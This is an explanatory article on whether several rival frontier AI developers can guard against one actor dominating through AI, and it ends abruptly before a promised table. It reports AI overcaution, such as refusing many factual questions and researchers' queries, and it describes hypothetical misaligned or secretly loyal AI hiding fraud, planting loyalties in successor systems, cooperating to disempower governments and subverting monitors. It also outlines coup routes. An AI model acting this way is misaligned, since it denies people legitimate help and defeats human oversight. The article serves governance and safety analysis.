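# Several independent frontier AI projects as a safeguard against dominance by one

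## What counts as several independent frontier projects

Keeping several independent AI developers at the frontier is a proposed safeguard against one company or government using advanced AI to dominate everyone else. The worry arises because people increasingly need AI to defend themselves against AI. Software developers already rely on it to find and patch security holes before attackers, who also have AI, can use them. In a 2026 post on the blog Planned Obsolescence, Ajeya Cotra, who writes about the risks of advanced AI, suggested that auditors may come to need AI to catch fraud that AI commits, and that police may need it against drones that can hunt down anyone anywhere.

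None of this gives one company unusual power as long as the defender can buy from somebody other than the attacker. But if one company pulled so far ahead that every other system was useless against its own, the police, the army and the auditors would have to buy their protection from the company they most need protection from. Cotra gives the example of Anthropic's AI model Claude, writing that we might be "forced to rely entirely on Claude to protect ourselves from Claude".

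The proposed safeguard is to keep several developers at about the same level. Someone outside the leading company would then have a system good enough to inspect the leader's, and customers would have alternatives.

### The terms

A **frontier project** is an organisation, private or public, that trains AI systems at or near the highest level of capability at the time. A hospital that adapts a model it has bought does not count, nor does a start-up that builds an app on Claude. "At or near" is imprecise, so any list involves judgement. The main developers in late 2026 are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Elon Musk's xAI and Chinese companies such as Alibaba. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all released new flagship models within ten days in November, according to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026).

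The **lead** is the gap between the first project and the next. People measure it in either calendar time or capability, and the two are easy to confuse. In calendar time, it is how long the runner-up needs to get to where the leader is today. In capability, it is how much better the leader's system is on the same day. Suppose the runner-up is three months behind. At an ordinary pace of progress, the leader's model is somewhat better. If AI systems do the research and it runs, for illustration, ten times as fast, those three months hold two and a half years of progress at the old pace. So a project can stay the same number of months behind and still stop being competitive. Cotra makes this point about the top three American companies, which by her account have been within a few months of one another for the last couple of years.

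A **takeoff** is the period in which AI goes from automating AI research to far surpassing human experts. *Extreme power concentration*, a page from the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, illustrates it with a made-up company, Apex AI. In 2029, Apex builds an AI that does AI research as well as human scientists. That AI improves its successor, which improves the next one, and capabilities rise very fast. Nobody knows whether a takeoff will happen or how long it would last. 80,000 Hours acknowledges that the feedback loop might never start, or might fizzle out and let companies that had fallen behind catch up.

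A takeoff could give one project a **decisive strategic advantage**, a lead large enough to let its holder overpower all rivals, including governments. For example, a company might use its AI workforce to develop, within months, weapons that a national army could not withstand. The term is usually traced to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. A 2020 glossary entry on the EA Forum, a discussion site of the effective altruism movement, adds that the advantage is relative to its time. A technology that would have won its owner the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today. So whether an AI system confers such an advantage depends on what rivals have. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026), a paper on how other governments might see an American lead in AI, also requires the holder to be able "to sustain that position indefinitely", and treats the technical possibility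 of this as deeply uncertain.

**Single-actor dominance** is broader. It means that one company, government or small group holds so much AI-based power that nobody else can constrain it, whether or not it could win a war. In the Apex story, by 2035 the company's executives and their partners at a second firm could seize the government council that runs American AI. They have no need to, because their systems draft most of the proposals and evaluate the options, shaping the council's decisions through many small recommendations. Dominance can also stop at a national border, unlike what Bostrom calls a singleton, a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) describes how a project might turn dominance into a singleton by using a decisive strategic advantage to stop all other AI programmes by force. If that is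 right, a field that shrinks to one project, even briefly, may never have several again.

**Misalignment** means that an AI system pursues goals that its developers did not intend. A bank might train a system to reduce the number of fraud cases and end up with one that hides fraud from the auditors, because that also reduces the number. A **secret loyalty** is a hidden disposition to serve a particular person or group, which someone has trained into an AI system. Military robots would have one if they passed every security test and later obeyed the chief executive of the company that built them. The distinction matters for the safeguard because a rival has every reason to expose a loyalty to someone else's chief executive, whereas misalignment could appear in all the projects at once, since they train their systems in broadly similar ways. Cotra imagines badly misaligned systems running both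 the American and the Chinese military. Even without a shared goal, they might cooperate to disempower both governments.

The remaining terms concern the risks of rivalry. **Racing** is moving faster, or spending less on safety, than one would without rivals, as when a company cuts two months of testing to one because a competitor is about to release. A **common rule** is a limit on the pace of development that binds every frontier project, such as a ceiling on the computing power used in a single training run. The **hazard** is the chance per month of a catastrophe, given that none has happened yet. With a hazard of 1 percent a month, the chance of getting through a year without a catastrophe is 0.99^12, or about 88.6 percent, so the chance of a catastrophe that year is about 11.4 percent.

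### Number, closeness and separate control

**Pluralism** means that several frontier projects exist, they are close in capability, and different people control them. A field can meet any two of these conditions and still offer little protection against dominance by one project.

The simplest criterion is the number of projects. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), a research note by Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson, points out that removing a project's competitors also removes the people outside it who have both the technical expertise and the incentive to expose its malpractice. (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, AI that can do most intellectual work about as well as people.) Outside experts without a frontier project of their own might have the incentive but lack the technical expertise needed.

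The number of projects matters only if they are close in capability. A project two years behind still trains and sells models, but it could hardly tell whether the leader's newest system carries a secret loyalty. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a longer report by Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Hadshar, says that projects with similar capabilities could deploy AI systems that monitor each other in high-stakes settings, and that a large lead for one project makes this impossible.

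Separate control is the hardest condition to check from outside, because it depends on who can give orders, and that may not follow company lines. Hadshar and Davidson expect AGI projects to work closely with the US government however many there are, and the government has only one President. With many projects, he can give each one little attention. With two or three, each might be so close to the same officials that a dispute between them would mean little. The Apex story shows how separate control can be lost. Apex's competitors are only months behind and begin takeoffs of their own, so the conditions of number and closeness are both met. Then the government, afraid of China, consolidates all American AI development under one council, for which Apex supplies the security systems, data analysis and AI advisers. A second company, Paradox AI, still exists years later, and citizens can choose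 which company's assistant to ask for advice, but by then the choice protects nobody.

One project can also gain control through the supply chain. Suppose an army buys its drones from four manufacturers so that no single one can turn the fleet against the state. If all four use the same frontier project's AI to design and pilot the drones, that project might subvert the whole fleet. Forethought's report on coups therefore recommends that the manufacturers' AI come from several projects.

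Whether a Chinese project counts as a second project alongside an American one also depends on whose dominance one fears. It might well keep an American company from dominating the world. But it would be no use to Americans who want someone to vet the AI in their own government agencies and armed forces, since no American government would give it access. The 2024 note concerns only Western projects and treats China mainly as the competitor.

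### Why a count of company names misleads

Published counts of the leading AI companies in late 2026 ranged from two to six. *The Anthropic IPO turned AI into a two-horse race* (Pejic, 2026) counted two, and TecAdmin referred to three big American labs. Amar Ujala's Hindi article *एआई की रेस हुई तेज* (2026) covered four companies, Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, which together launched 12 models in six weeks. International Business Times Australia's *Anthropic's 5 Biggest Rivals* (2026) counted six by including xAI and Microsoft. These counts were based on stock market prospects, model releases or commercial competition, and none considered whether the companies could restrain one another. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), an academic proposal for an allied joint project, did consider concentration of power and gave the number as "perhaps four".

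Ownership and partnerships also make independent projects harder to count. Google competes with Anthropic but also owns about 13.7 percent of it, International Business Times Australia reports, while Amazon owns about 14.7 percent. Microsoft competes with Anthropic for corporate customers and is OpenAI's largest partner. Apple puts its own name on its models, but *AI in 2026* (Shivam, 2026) describes a multiyear agreement to base future Apple models on Google's Gemini. Those models would provide little independent check on a Gemini system.

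The effective number of projects is a way to put part of this into a figure. Political scientists use the same formula to compare party systems, where a parliament with two large parties and six tiny ones behaves more like a two-party parliament than an eight-party one. Give each project its share of the total, written as a fraction, square the shares, add them up, and divide one by the sum:

N = 1 / (s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²)

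If three projects have shares of 50, 30 and 20 percent, the squares of the shares are 0.25, 0.09 and 0.04, which add up to 0.38. The effective number of projects is 1 / 0.38, or about 2.6. If the two smaller projects turn out to have the same owner, the shares become 50 and 50, the squares add up to 0.5, and the effective number falls to 2. The effective number equals the plain count only when all shares are equal.

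| Situation | Shares to enter (percent) | Effective number |
|---|---|---|
| Three equal projects | 33.3, 33.3, 33.3 | 3.0 |
| Three unequal projects | 50, 30, 20 | 2.6 |
| One owner controls the two smaller ones | 50, 50 | 2.0 |
| The largest controls the smallest | 70, 30 | 1.7 |
| One giant and two stragglers | 90, 5, 5 | 1.2 |

Anyone using the formula has to decide what the shares measure and when two projects have the same owner. Computing power is probably the best measure, since it limits how many AI researchers a project can run during a takeoff, but revenue or users would give other answers. Google's 13.7 percent stake in Anthropic does not let it run the company, so counting the two as one project would be wrong. Treating them as fully independent isn't quite right either, because Google gains when Anthropic does. It is more accurate to calculate the sum both ways and report the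 range.

The number also doesn't measure how close the projects are in capability. Three projects with equal computing power score the maximum of 3 even if one has found a far better training method and is well ahead of the others. In the case where the two smaller projects come under one owner, the score drops from 2.6 to 2, although the leader now faces a rival its own size, which might be a better check on it than two weaker ones. The number helps avoid counting projects that are separate only in name, and a fall in it is a reason to examine the change more closely.

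### Where the proposal comes from

The idea took its present shape in a debate over whether to merge Western AGI development into a single project, which some people were proposing by 2024. Hadshar and Davidson published their note that December because they thought nobody had examined the question in enough detail. Their best guess was that merging would do more harm than good because it would concentrate power, but they called the matter very unclear and listed ways they might be wrong.

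The coups report followed in April 2025. It described a more specific danger, that a small group, perhaps a single person, could use AI to seize a state, even an established democracy. It also turned a preference for several projects into advice that governments buy the AI for critical systems from multiple independent providers and avoid centralisation unless they need it to reduce other risks. Davidson and his co-authors did not think several projects would be enough. They thought a serious risk of a coup would remain even among similarly capable companies, and they expected the number of frontier projects to fall as training costs rise, AI research speeds up and governments step in.

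In a 2026 post, Cotra considers trying to ensure that several AI companies are always at the same capability level. She writes that this conflicts with the effort to keep AI systems themselves from taking over, since a tighter race leaves developers less slack for safety work, and that parity is hard to engineer precisely. She is more hopeful about two other rules, which would require companies to sell outsiders any model they use internally and to train their models to obey the law rather than the company.

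## How rival projects limit one another's power

How much protection rivals offer depends on how someone would try to seize power with AI. Forethought's report on coups gives the most detailed account. Davidson and his co-authors point out that every ruler so far, even a dictator, has needed soldiers, officials and workers, any of whom could refuse to cooperate. They argue that AI able to do these jobs as well as people do would remove this limit and open three routes to power.

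### Three routes to a seizure of power

One route to dominance is for a few people to have and use exclusive access to AI that is far better than anyone else's at designing weapons, hacking or planning. In one of the report's invented scenarios, a company automates its own AI research, replaces all its staff, takes in trillions of dollars and builds factories and general-purpose robots. When the government tries to break the company up, the chief executive orders the robots to make tiny drones, which disable key officials and patrol the capital. He doesn't need to defeat the whole army. According to the report, past coups have succeeded with a few battalions, as long as the plotters could keep everyone else from intervening.

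Another route is a secret loyalty. A chief executive whose AI workers obey only him could tell them to hide a loyalty to him in the next generation of systems. That generation would hide it in its successor, and so on until the army buys robots that carry it. Researchers have already built "sleeper agents", AI models that hide their true goals until they can act on them. The authors think it would be very difficult today to plant a secret loyalty in a prominent system without anyone noticing, because it takes a lot of technical work. They expect that obstacle to fade once AI does the work.

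The last route does not require secrecy. A president, as commander-in-chief, insists that military robots follow his orders. The military buys the robots in a hurry during a crisis, and the developer trains them to follow both the law and the president without specifying which takes priority. When the president gives an illegal order that human soldiers might have refused, some of the robots carry it out. A civil service could also carry out illegal orders if AI had replaced the officials who would have objected or told the press.

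Rivals could get in the way on each of these routes, though not equally on all of them.

### Selling strong AI to outsiders

Companies that compete for customers release better systems sooner and charge less for them. Their customers include people who might have to resist a seizure of power, such as auditors, journalists, opposition parties and army engineers. In its 2024 note, Forethought contrasts this with a single project, which would have less reason to sell its best system because it would have no competitors. A government could order a lone project to sell, or let many companies resell its models. Hadshar and Davidson think this would be less robust, because it would depend on a policy that a government can reverse. A company that stops selling while others continue loses its customers to them.

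Selling access to AI mainly helps prevent exclusive access, and only to abilities that some company is willing to sell. Forethought expects developers to withhold the abilities most useful in a coup, such as weapons research and advanced hacking. They would have good reason to, since terrorists could buy them too. Less dangerous abilities reach customers late, because companies already use new models internally for months before releasing them. Once AI speeds up AI research, internal models could become far more capable than public ones in that time. Competition for customers may also restrain companies less by then. If a company can earn more by using its AI for its own research than by renting it out, it has less reason to fear losing customers.

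The seller also sets the terms. In *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, Andy Konwinski, a co-founder of the data company Databricks, writes that Anthropic had a policy that could silently degrade Claude's answers when a user seemed to be training a competing AI system. Researchers objected and Anthropic reversed the policy. Users who knew about the policy could have switched to another company, but a user whose answers got worse without explanation had no reason to leave.

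Konwinski argues more broadly that a handful of closed companies is already a concentration of power. Training a new frontier model costs billions of dollars, he writes, and universities can hardly get access to the best systems. He wants an open, publicly supported research commons, though he concedes that its budget would not match those of the largest companies. His objection is fair, because several companies could limit one another quite well while everyone else still depended on them.

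### Exposing what a rival hides

A company that catches a competitor's model deceiving customers can win some of those customers. It also knows where to look, because it trains similar systems itself. In one scenario in Forethought's report, the head of a single government project makes every new system secretly loyal to him, and outside testers never find out because nobody else's technology comes close to the project's. A rival at the same level would at least have the tools to look.

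A rival can easily question an AI product that is on sale, but a proper search for a secret loyalty requires more access. The report calls for auditors to see the model's internals, its training data, the training code and the record of changes to that code, because signs that someone planted a loyalty may be much easier to spot there than in the model's answers. Companies are unlikely to give all of that to a competitor. Rivals would probably help more by selling independent auditors an AI system as good as the one under inspection.

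In early summer 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's public models, and they published the results that August. Each relaxed some of the filters around its models to allow the tests. Anthropic tested four OpenAI models for flattery of users, willingness to help with misuse, self-preservation and the ability to undermine oversight. It concluded that OpenAI's reasoning model o3 behaved as well as its own models or better, but that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were too willing to help simulated users with harmful requests. OpenAI found that Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 were good at putting a developer's instructions ahead of a user's conflicting ones. The Claude models resisted jailbreaks (prompts designed to talk a model out of its rules) less well than o3, and in a test of factual accuracy they refused to answer up to 70 percent of the questions.

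Each company found real faults in the other's models, and Anthropic rated a competitor's model above some of its own. The exercise is much weaker evidence that rivals would catch a plot. Neither company searched for secret loyalties or saw the other's training data. The tests covered only models already on sale, whereas a plotter would rely on models in internal use. Both companies had also agreed to take part, which an executive with something to hide would not do.

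A project can also test its rivals' models without their permission. In October 2025, Anthropic released Petri, a tool that uses one AI to probe another through simulated conversations, and tried it on 14 models from several developers. Its own Claude Sonnet 4.5 ranked safest, narrowly ahead of OpenAI's GPT-5. Anthropic had an interest in that result, but the tool is public, so others can run the tests themselves.

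Competition also led OpenAI to criticize its rivals publicly in February 2026, when it announced a contract with the US military. In *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), OpenAI claimed that other laboratories had reduced or removed their guardrails in national security work and relied mainly on usage policies. It named no one in that sentence, but the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) supports part of the claim for Anthropic. According to the order, Anthropic's limits on military use were purely contractual, and Anthropic could not enforce them technically or directly see how the military used Claude. OpenAI was promoting its own contract, but its criticism gave outsiders useful information about a rival's safeguards.

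### Guarding against one developer's AI with another's

An army could let one company's AI fly its drones and have a second company's AI check what the drones are doing and warn human officers. To stage a coup, the first company's chief executive would then have to subvert the monitor as well as activate a loyalty hidden in the drones. One company's AI can also close the security holes that another company's AI might exploit, if it finds them first. Forethought recommends using strong hacking abilities to secure AI projects, governments and essential infrastructure before releasing those abilities more widely.

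A large lead by one project defeats this check, and a smaller lead can too if everyone chooses the best product. In another of the report's scenarios, a military can get strategic advice from several AI providers, but one system is better than the others, so most personnel use it. A group of officers hacks that system, which then tells everyone at once that a coup has broad support and has already succeeded. Nobody seriously resists, even though other providers were available. Something similar could happen if one project's AI designed most of the army's equipment and reused the same software throughout, because a few security flaws might then let an attacker into most of it.

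Buying from several suppliers may not be enough either, and can even increase the risk. Suppose, purely for illustration, that each developer has a 5 percent chance of having planted a secret loyalty in the military systems it supplies, independently of the others. If the army has one supplier, the risk is 5 percent. If it divides its forces equally among four, the result depends on how much of the army a plotter needs:

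| Suppliers | What a coup requires | Chance that it is possible |
|---|---|---|
| One | That supplier | 5% |
| Four | Any one of the four | 1 − 0.95⁴ ≈ 18.5% |
| Four | At least two of the four | ≈ 1.4% |

When an army buys AI from four companies, any of them might attempt a coup. If control of one company's share is enough to succeed, the army is worse off than with a single supplier.

Forethought recommends having enough suppliers that subverting any one of them would not make a coup possible. This is a demanding standard, because Forethought also notes that a few battalions can be enough for a coup, and a quarter of an automated army is far larger than that. If one of four equal suppliers were subverted, the forces supplied by the other three would have to be able to fight back quickly. A monitor from another company helps because it can raise the alarm before the fighting starts. Forethought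 also proposes a human-controlled remote off-switch for autonomous weapons that doesn't depend on the AI behaving as intended.

All this assumes that the monitor would not side with the system it is monitoring, which is a separate worry about misaligned AI.

### Switching to another supplier

A government with several AI suppliers can insist on an audit, reject a price or drop a company it distrusts, because it can switch to another. It has little leverage over a sole supplier, and a developer whose AI alone runs the tax office and the power grid could get its way just by threatening to withdraw. A dispute between Anthropic and the US military in 2026 shows how switching works in practice.

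American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Anthropic's usage policy for the military had always banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025, the Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, told Anthropic to replace its restrictions with permission for "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept those two bans.

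According to facts that the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California treats as undisputed, Secretary Pete Hegseth told Anthropic on 24 February 2026 that his department "had many other vendors to choose from". He gave the company three days to agree. Otherwise, he would label it a supply chain risk and bar it from working with the Department, its partners and other federal agencies. Or he might use the Defense Production Act, which gives the government powers over private industry, to make Anthropic provide Claude without the restrictions. These threats don't fit together well, because compelling a supplier suggests that the government can't do without it, while blacklisting it suggests that the government can replace it.

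Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next afternoon, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and within hours OpenAI had an agreement with the Department of War. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's case summary, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the Department then cancelled its contracts with Anthropic, began removing Claude from its systems and barred its contractors from using the company as a subcontractor. It also required Anthropic to keep providing Claude for up to six months. A military needs time to change its AI, even when it has a willing replacement.

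It is less clear what the Department gained. Tom's Hardware, in *OpenAI strikes deal with Pentagon following Claude blacklisting*, judged OpenAI's conditions "functionally identical" to those the Department had just rejected, but the wording OpenAI published does differ. It permits "all lawful purposes" and bars the AI from independently directing autonomous weapons only where law, regulation or Department policy requires human control, so the Department's own policy sets part of the limit. OpenAI argues that the contract holds the Department to the current versions of those policies, even if they change later. It also says that its models run only in the cloud, which would not allow them to power fully autonomous weapons, and that its own staff and filters stay involved. On 2 March, OpenAI added a clause against intentional domestic surveillance, including through personal data bought from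 companies.

The Department had a replacement for Anthropic the same day, even though OpenAI asked it to offer the same terms to every AI company and said that Anthropic should not be labelled a supply chain risk. Employees of OpenAI and Google also filed, in a personal capacity, a brief supporting Anthropic.

People who favour several projects should take the government's side seriously, because a company that can veto a military operation has power that voters did not give it. The law firm Steptoe reports in *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) that the Department feared people could die if a model refused to cooperate during an operation. On this view, switching developers worked as it should, because it kept one developer from dictating terms to an elected government. On Anthropic's view, the restrictions protected citizens from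 surveillance and soldiers from unreliable weapons, and switching helped the government avoid them. A customer can switch whether or not the restrictions are justified.

So switching developers would also help a president planning a coup. Suppose each developer has a 10 percent chance of agreeing to some improper request, independently of the others. With one developer, the president has a 10 percent chance of success. With five, he fails only if all of them refuse, so his chance of success is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41 percent. The same formula applies to exposure, so adding rivals raises both the chance that at least one speaks up and the chance that at least one agrees.

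Forethought lists contract terms among the safeguards that a power-seeking leader would find harder to remove, since a government can't change a supplier's terms on its own. But in 2026, the Department could avoid Anthropic's terms by switching to another supplier.

A developer that refuses the government is best protected by a product that others can't match. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California noted that the Department kept pursuing a contract with Anthropic immediately after the ban, writing "we are very close here". By August, the government was discussing work with Anthropic on a new model, Mythos, in sensitive areas. Apparently the other vendors were not perfect substitutes. But this protection is strongest for a developer far ahead of everyone else, which is also the one that most needs restraining.

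### Keeping the state and the developers apart

When a government merges with a frontier project, the project gains money, legal powers and soldiers, and the government gains the project's AI. This leaves one centre of power instead of two. Forethought's point that there is only one President implies that a government would merge less completely with five projects than with one.

The argument is convincing for close cooperation, which takes meetings, shared staff and trust, but weaker for demands that an official can write down once. In a January 2026 memo, Hegseth instructed his department to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services, which applied to five companies as easily as to one. Trump issued his order to stop using Claude as a social media post. With more projects, a president has less time to run each of them, but he can still give them all the same instruction.

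As a separate company with its own money, customers and lawyers, Anthropic could sue, which a project inside the government could hardly have done. It went to two courts because the Department had relied on two different laws. In August 2026, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled that the Department was free to choose its supplier but that the broader measures were unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's public criticism. The court also found that Anthropic could not access Claude once the Department had installed it in a national security system. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model.

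The federal appeals court in Washington reached a different result on 25 September, upholding by two votes to one Anthropic's exclusion from the Department's supply chain under a 2018 law on federal purchasing. According to Steptoe, the majority held that this law, unlike the one in the California case, covers suppliers with no hostile intent. The government had shown that Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency and that Anthropic had said a possible military operation would breach its terms. The dissenting judge thought the law did require malicious intent.

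Excluding a project also makes it harder to divide military work among several suppliers. If an army excludes one of four frontier projects, the other three each supply a larger share of its AI.

### Which checks bear on which route

| Check | Exclusive access | Secret loyalties | AI in place of people who could refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selling | Narrows the gap, except for abilities nobody sells | Gives auditors strong tools | Little effect |
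| Exposure | Rivals may notice that a company is hiding a far stronger system | The main check, if rivals are close and auditors get access | Can publicise the danger, but the loyalty is already open |
| Defence | Protects against hacking by the strongest project | Another company's monitor can raise the alarm | Little effect if the same leader commands the monitor |
| Switching | Ends dependence on one supplier | Lets a customer drop a suspect company | Can backfire: the leader looks for a willing supplier |
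| Separation | Leaves more centres of power | Leaves more outsiders who could investigate | Helps only if developers refuse and can survive refusing |

Rival projects offer the least protection in the right-hand column. When a president openly demands obedient robots, rivals have nothing to expose, and having several developers gives him more companies to ask. Protection here has to come from other sources, such as laws on what military AI may do or a rule that no single person may command too much of it.

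The checks in the other two columns fail if the rivals stop acting as rivals, which could happen because they collude or because a state puts pressure on all of them.

### Collusion

The executives of two leading companies might agree to share power, as the leaders of Apex and Paradox do in 80,000 Hours' story. It seems more likely that companies would quietly agree not to look too closely at one another's systems, so that each avoids scrutiny of its own. Both kinds of agreement are easier with three companies than with ten, and easier still where companies own parts of one another, as Google owns part of Anthropic. But every company in such an agreement has a reason to expose the others, because it could then take their customers.

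The 2026 dispute shows little sign of a cartel. OpenAI publicly criticised other companies' safeguards and took the contract that Anthropic had lost, whereas members of a cartel would have refused together.

Some coordination among the companies would help. OpenAI published three red lines, covering mass domestic surveillance, autonomous weapons and high-stakes automated decisions, and said that several other laboratories generally shared them. If the companies had all agreed to refuse contracts without Anthropic's two restrictions, the Department could not have found a replacement among them. But companies that can jointly refuse a president could also impose their terms on him when he is right. A law that set the same limits for every supplier would achieve the same thing with more legitimacy.

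### A state that leans on every developer at once

A state may be a greater danger to these checks than a cartel, because it can pressure companies that would never agree among themselves. If each of four rivals independently has a 50 percent chance of finding and reporting a secret loyalty, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.5⁴, or about 94 percent. A 30 percent chance that a secrecy order silences all four would lower the chance of exposure to 0.7 × 0.94, or about 66 percent. Adding more companies under the same government could not raise it above 70 percent.

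The Washington ruling may make such pressure easier. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), reports that the court found it sufficient that Anthropic trained the model and could in theory push updates to it. Every frontier developer trains its models and can update them, so the same reasoning could apply to any of them. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* makes a similar point about the ruling's reach. The ruling could turn a law associated with hostile or compromised suppliers into a tool against American companies whose restrictions conflict with the government's wishes.

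Managers at other developers can see what happened to Anthropic and drop a restriction before anyone asks them to. Outsiders would find this hard to detect, and the number of separate companies would stay the same.

The ruling may not be final. In October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case and warned, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*, that the decision leaves American companies at risk of punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands. The government opposed the request on 18 November. It argued that the case raises no legal questions of broad significance, according to Foretek (2026) in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably take the case, since it has reversed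 rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

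## How an extra competitor changes speed and safety effort

AI projects can keep one another from becoming dominant only if their capabilities are close, but that closeness may also make them rush. A company that expects a competitor to release a better model next month has a reason to cut its own testing short. In most of the mathematical models that economists and philosophers have built of this problem, an extra competitor makes the race faster and more dangerous. The size of the effect depends heavily on the assumptions, and in some versions the extra competitor makes the race safer.

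### Trading safety for speed

In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) imagine several teams trying to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a skill level, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum called μ, and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its skill minus its safety, and the team with the highest score finishes first. Only the winner's safety level then affects the outcome. If the winner chose 0.7, its AI has a 70 percent chance of working as intended and a 30 percent chance of causing a disaster.

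A successful AI is worth 1 to the team that builds it, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. When a rival succeeds, a team gets 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 the teams don't mind who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. If the maximum skill level μ is large, teams differ widely in skill and cutting precautions seldom changes who finishes first, but if μ is small, a mediocre team can win by taking fewer precautions.

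Suppose first that nobody knows how skilled any team is, their own included. A team that cuts its safety level s by a small amount d raises its chance of winning by d/μ. Winning instead of losing to an equally careful rival is worth s × e, so the team gains d × s × e/μ. The cost is the extra chance of disaster, d, which matters only if the team wins, and with n equal teams that happens one time in n. So the cost is d/n. Teams stop cutting when the gain equals the cost, which gives

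s = μ / (e × n)

or complete safety if the result is above 1. Doubling the number of teams halves the safety level. With μ and e both at 1, two teams each choose a safety level of 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50 percent. Five teams choose 0.2, and the chance of disaster is 80 percent.

Armstrong and his co-authors also solve the game for teams that know only their own skill and for teams that know everyone's. Their formulas give the following chances of disaster when enmity is 1:

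| What teams know | Skill counts little (μ = 1), two teams | Same, five teams | Skill counts a lot (μ = 10), two teams | Same, five teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's skill | 50% | 80% | 0% | 0% |
| Only their own | 67% | 83% | 1.3% | 0.5% |
| Everyone's | 67% | 83% | 9.7% | 21.9% |

Extra teams always make the race more dangerous when skill matters little, but they make it safer when skill matters a lot and each team knows only its own skill. In the second case, only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win when there are more teams.

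When every team's skill is public, the best team always wins, and the danger depends on how close the second-best team is. The winner can maintain a safety level equal to its lead over that team divided by the enmity between teams. If skill is spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average lead is 1/3 with two teams and 1/6 with five. Each additional team tends to shrink the lead, which lowers the safety level the winner can maintain.

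Pluralism needs projects that are closely matched and know a good deal about one another, but in this model both conditions raise the risk. Armstrong and colleagues found that teams are always safest when no team knows any team's skill, including its own, and they advise encouraging teams to merge except in a few special situations. Real frontier projects are probably nearest to the public-information case, since they publish test scores and anyone can try the models they sell, though not the ones they keep for internal use. But teams in the model learn only about skill. They can't see a rival's precautions and respond to them, as audits would allow.

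### Splitting a fixed pool of resources

In that model, a new team takes no resources from existing teams, but a real frontier project hires researchers and buys chips that other projects would have used. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) therefore assumes a fixed pool of resources for the whole industry. Each company divides its part between speed, which raises its chance of reaching AGI first, and safety, which makes AGI less likely to end in catastrophe but delays it. When more companies share the pool, a larger part of it goes to speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more dangerous.

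The model also has a critical market size, below which a company expects to gain from achieving AGI and above which it expects to lose but races anyway. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that AGI is worth 100 to the company that builds it and that a catastrophe costs every company 300. With few rivals, companies are careful, the chance of catastrophe is 10 percent, and the winner can expect 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 300, or 60. With many rivals, the chance of catastrophe rises to 30 percent, and the winner can expect 0.7 × 100 − 0.3 × 300, or −20. Every company would now prefer that nobody built AGI. But each still races, because a company that stays out while a rival builds AGI can expect −90, since it faces the same risk of catastrophe with no chance of the gain.

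Dziuda explained more simply, in an article by UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where she teaches, that companies outside the race would suffer from a catastrophe anyway, so "they may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins". Her co-author Ethan Bueno de Mesquita thinks this helps explain why AI executives ask for regulation while spending billions on the race, since a rule that binds everyone would let them slow down without losing ground. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) uses a different method, the theory of when to use an option to invest, and describes a similar trap, a "suicide region" in which rivals deploy AGI early although each expects to lose by it. The more damage a catastrophe would do, the further the rivals' timing is from the best timing for society.

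If every company gets more chips and money, AGI always arrives sooner, but the effect on danger depends on the critical size. In a field below that size, the extra resources lower the danger, because companies that stand to gain from AGI put enough of them into safety. In a field above it, they raise the danger. Limits on computing power could therefore increase the danger where there are only a few companies, and subsidies could increase it where there are many. Dziuda favours combining policies that keep the number of competitors low with support that gives the remaining ones enough resources for both safety and new capabilities. A government following this advice would need to know whether its industry is above or below the critical size. That depends on how likely a catastrophe is and how much the winner gets, and nobody can measure either.

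The effect of an extra competitor also depends on who it is. Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors find that a cautious public project could help in some circumstances. According to UChicago Harris, such a project would offer a safer path to AGI and encourage the private companies to be more careful. So a new entrant that cares more about safety than about winning could slow the whole field.

*Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn 2025), written a year earlier by one of the three, comes to nearly the opposite conclusion about the number of competitors. In its model, each company chooses how loosely to restrict its AI. Looser restrictions make a stronger product, but beyond some unknown point they cause a catastrophe for everybody. The loosest company alone determines the risk, so a more careful company gains nothing from caution and loosens its restrictions to match.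 In equilibrium, all companies are equally loose, and the company that most wants to win determines how loose they are.

Polborn found that a single developer would be the safest and two competitors the most dangerous, with the danger falling as more join. When there are many rivals, being slightly bolder is less likely to decide who wins, while being wiped out is just as bad however many there are. The chances of catastrophe below come from his worked example, in which winning is worth a tenth as much as avoiding a catastrophe. In the example, α measures how strongly the prize goes to the strongest product.

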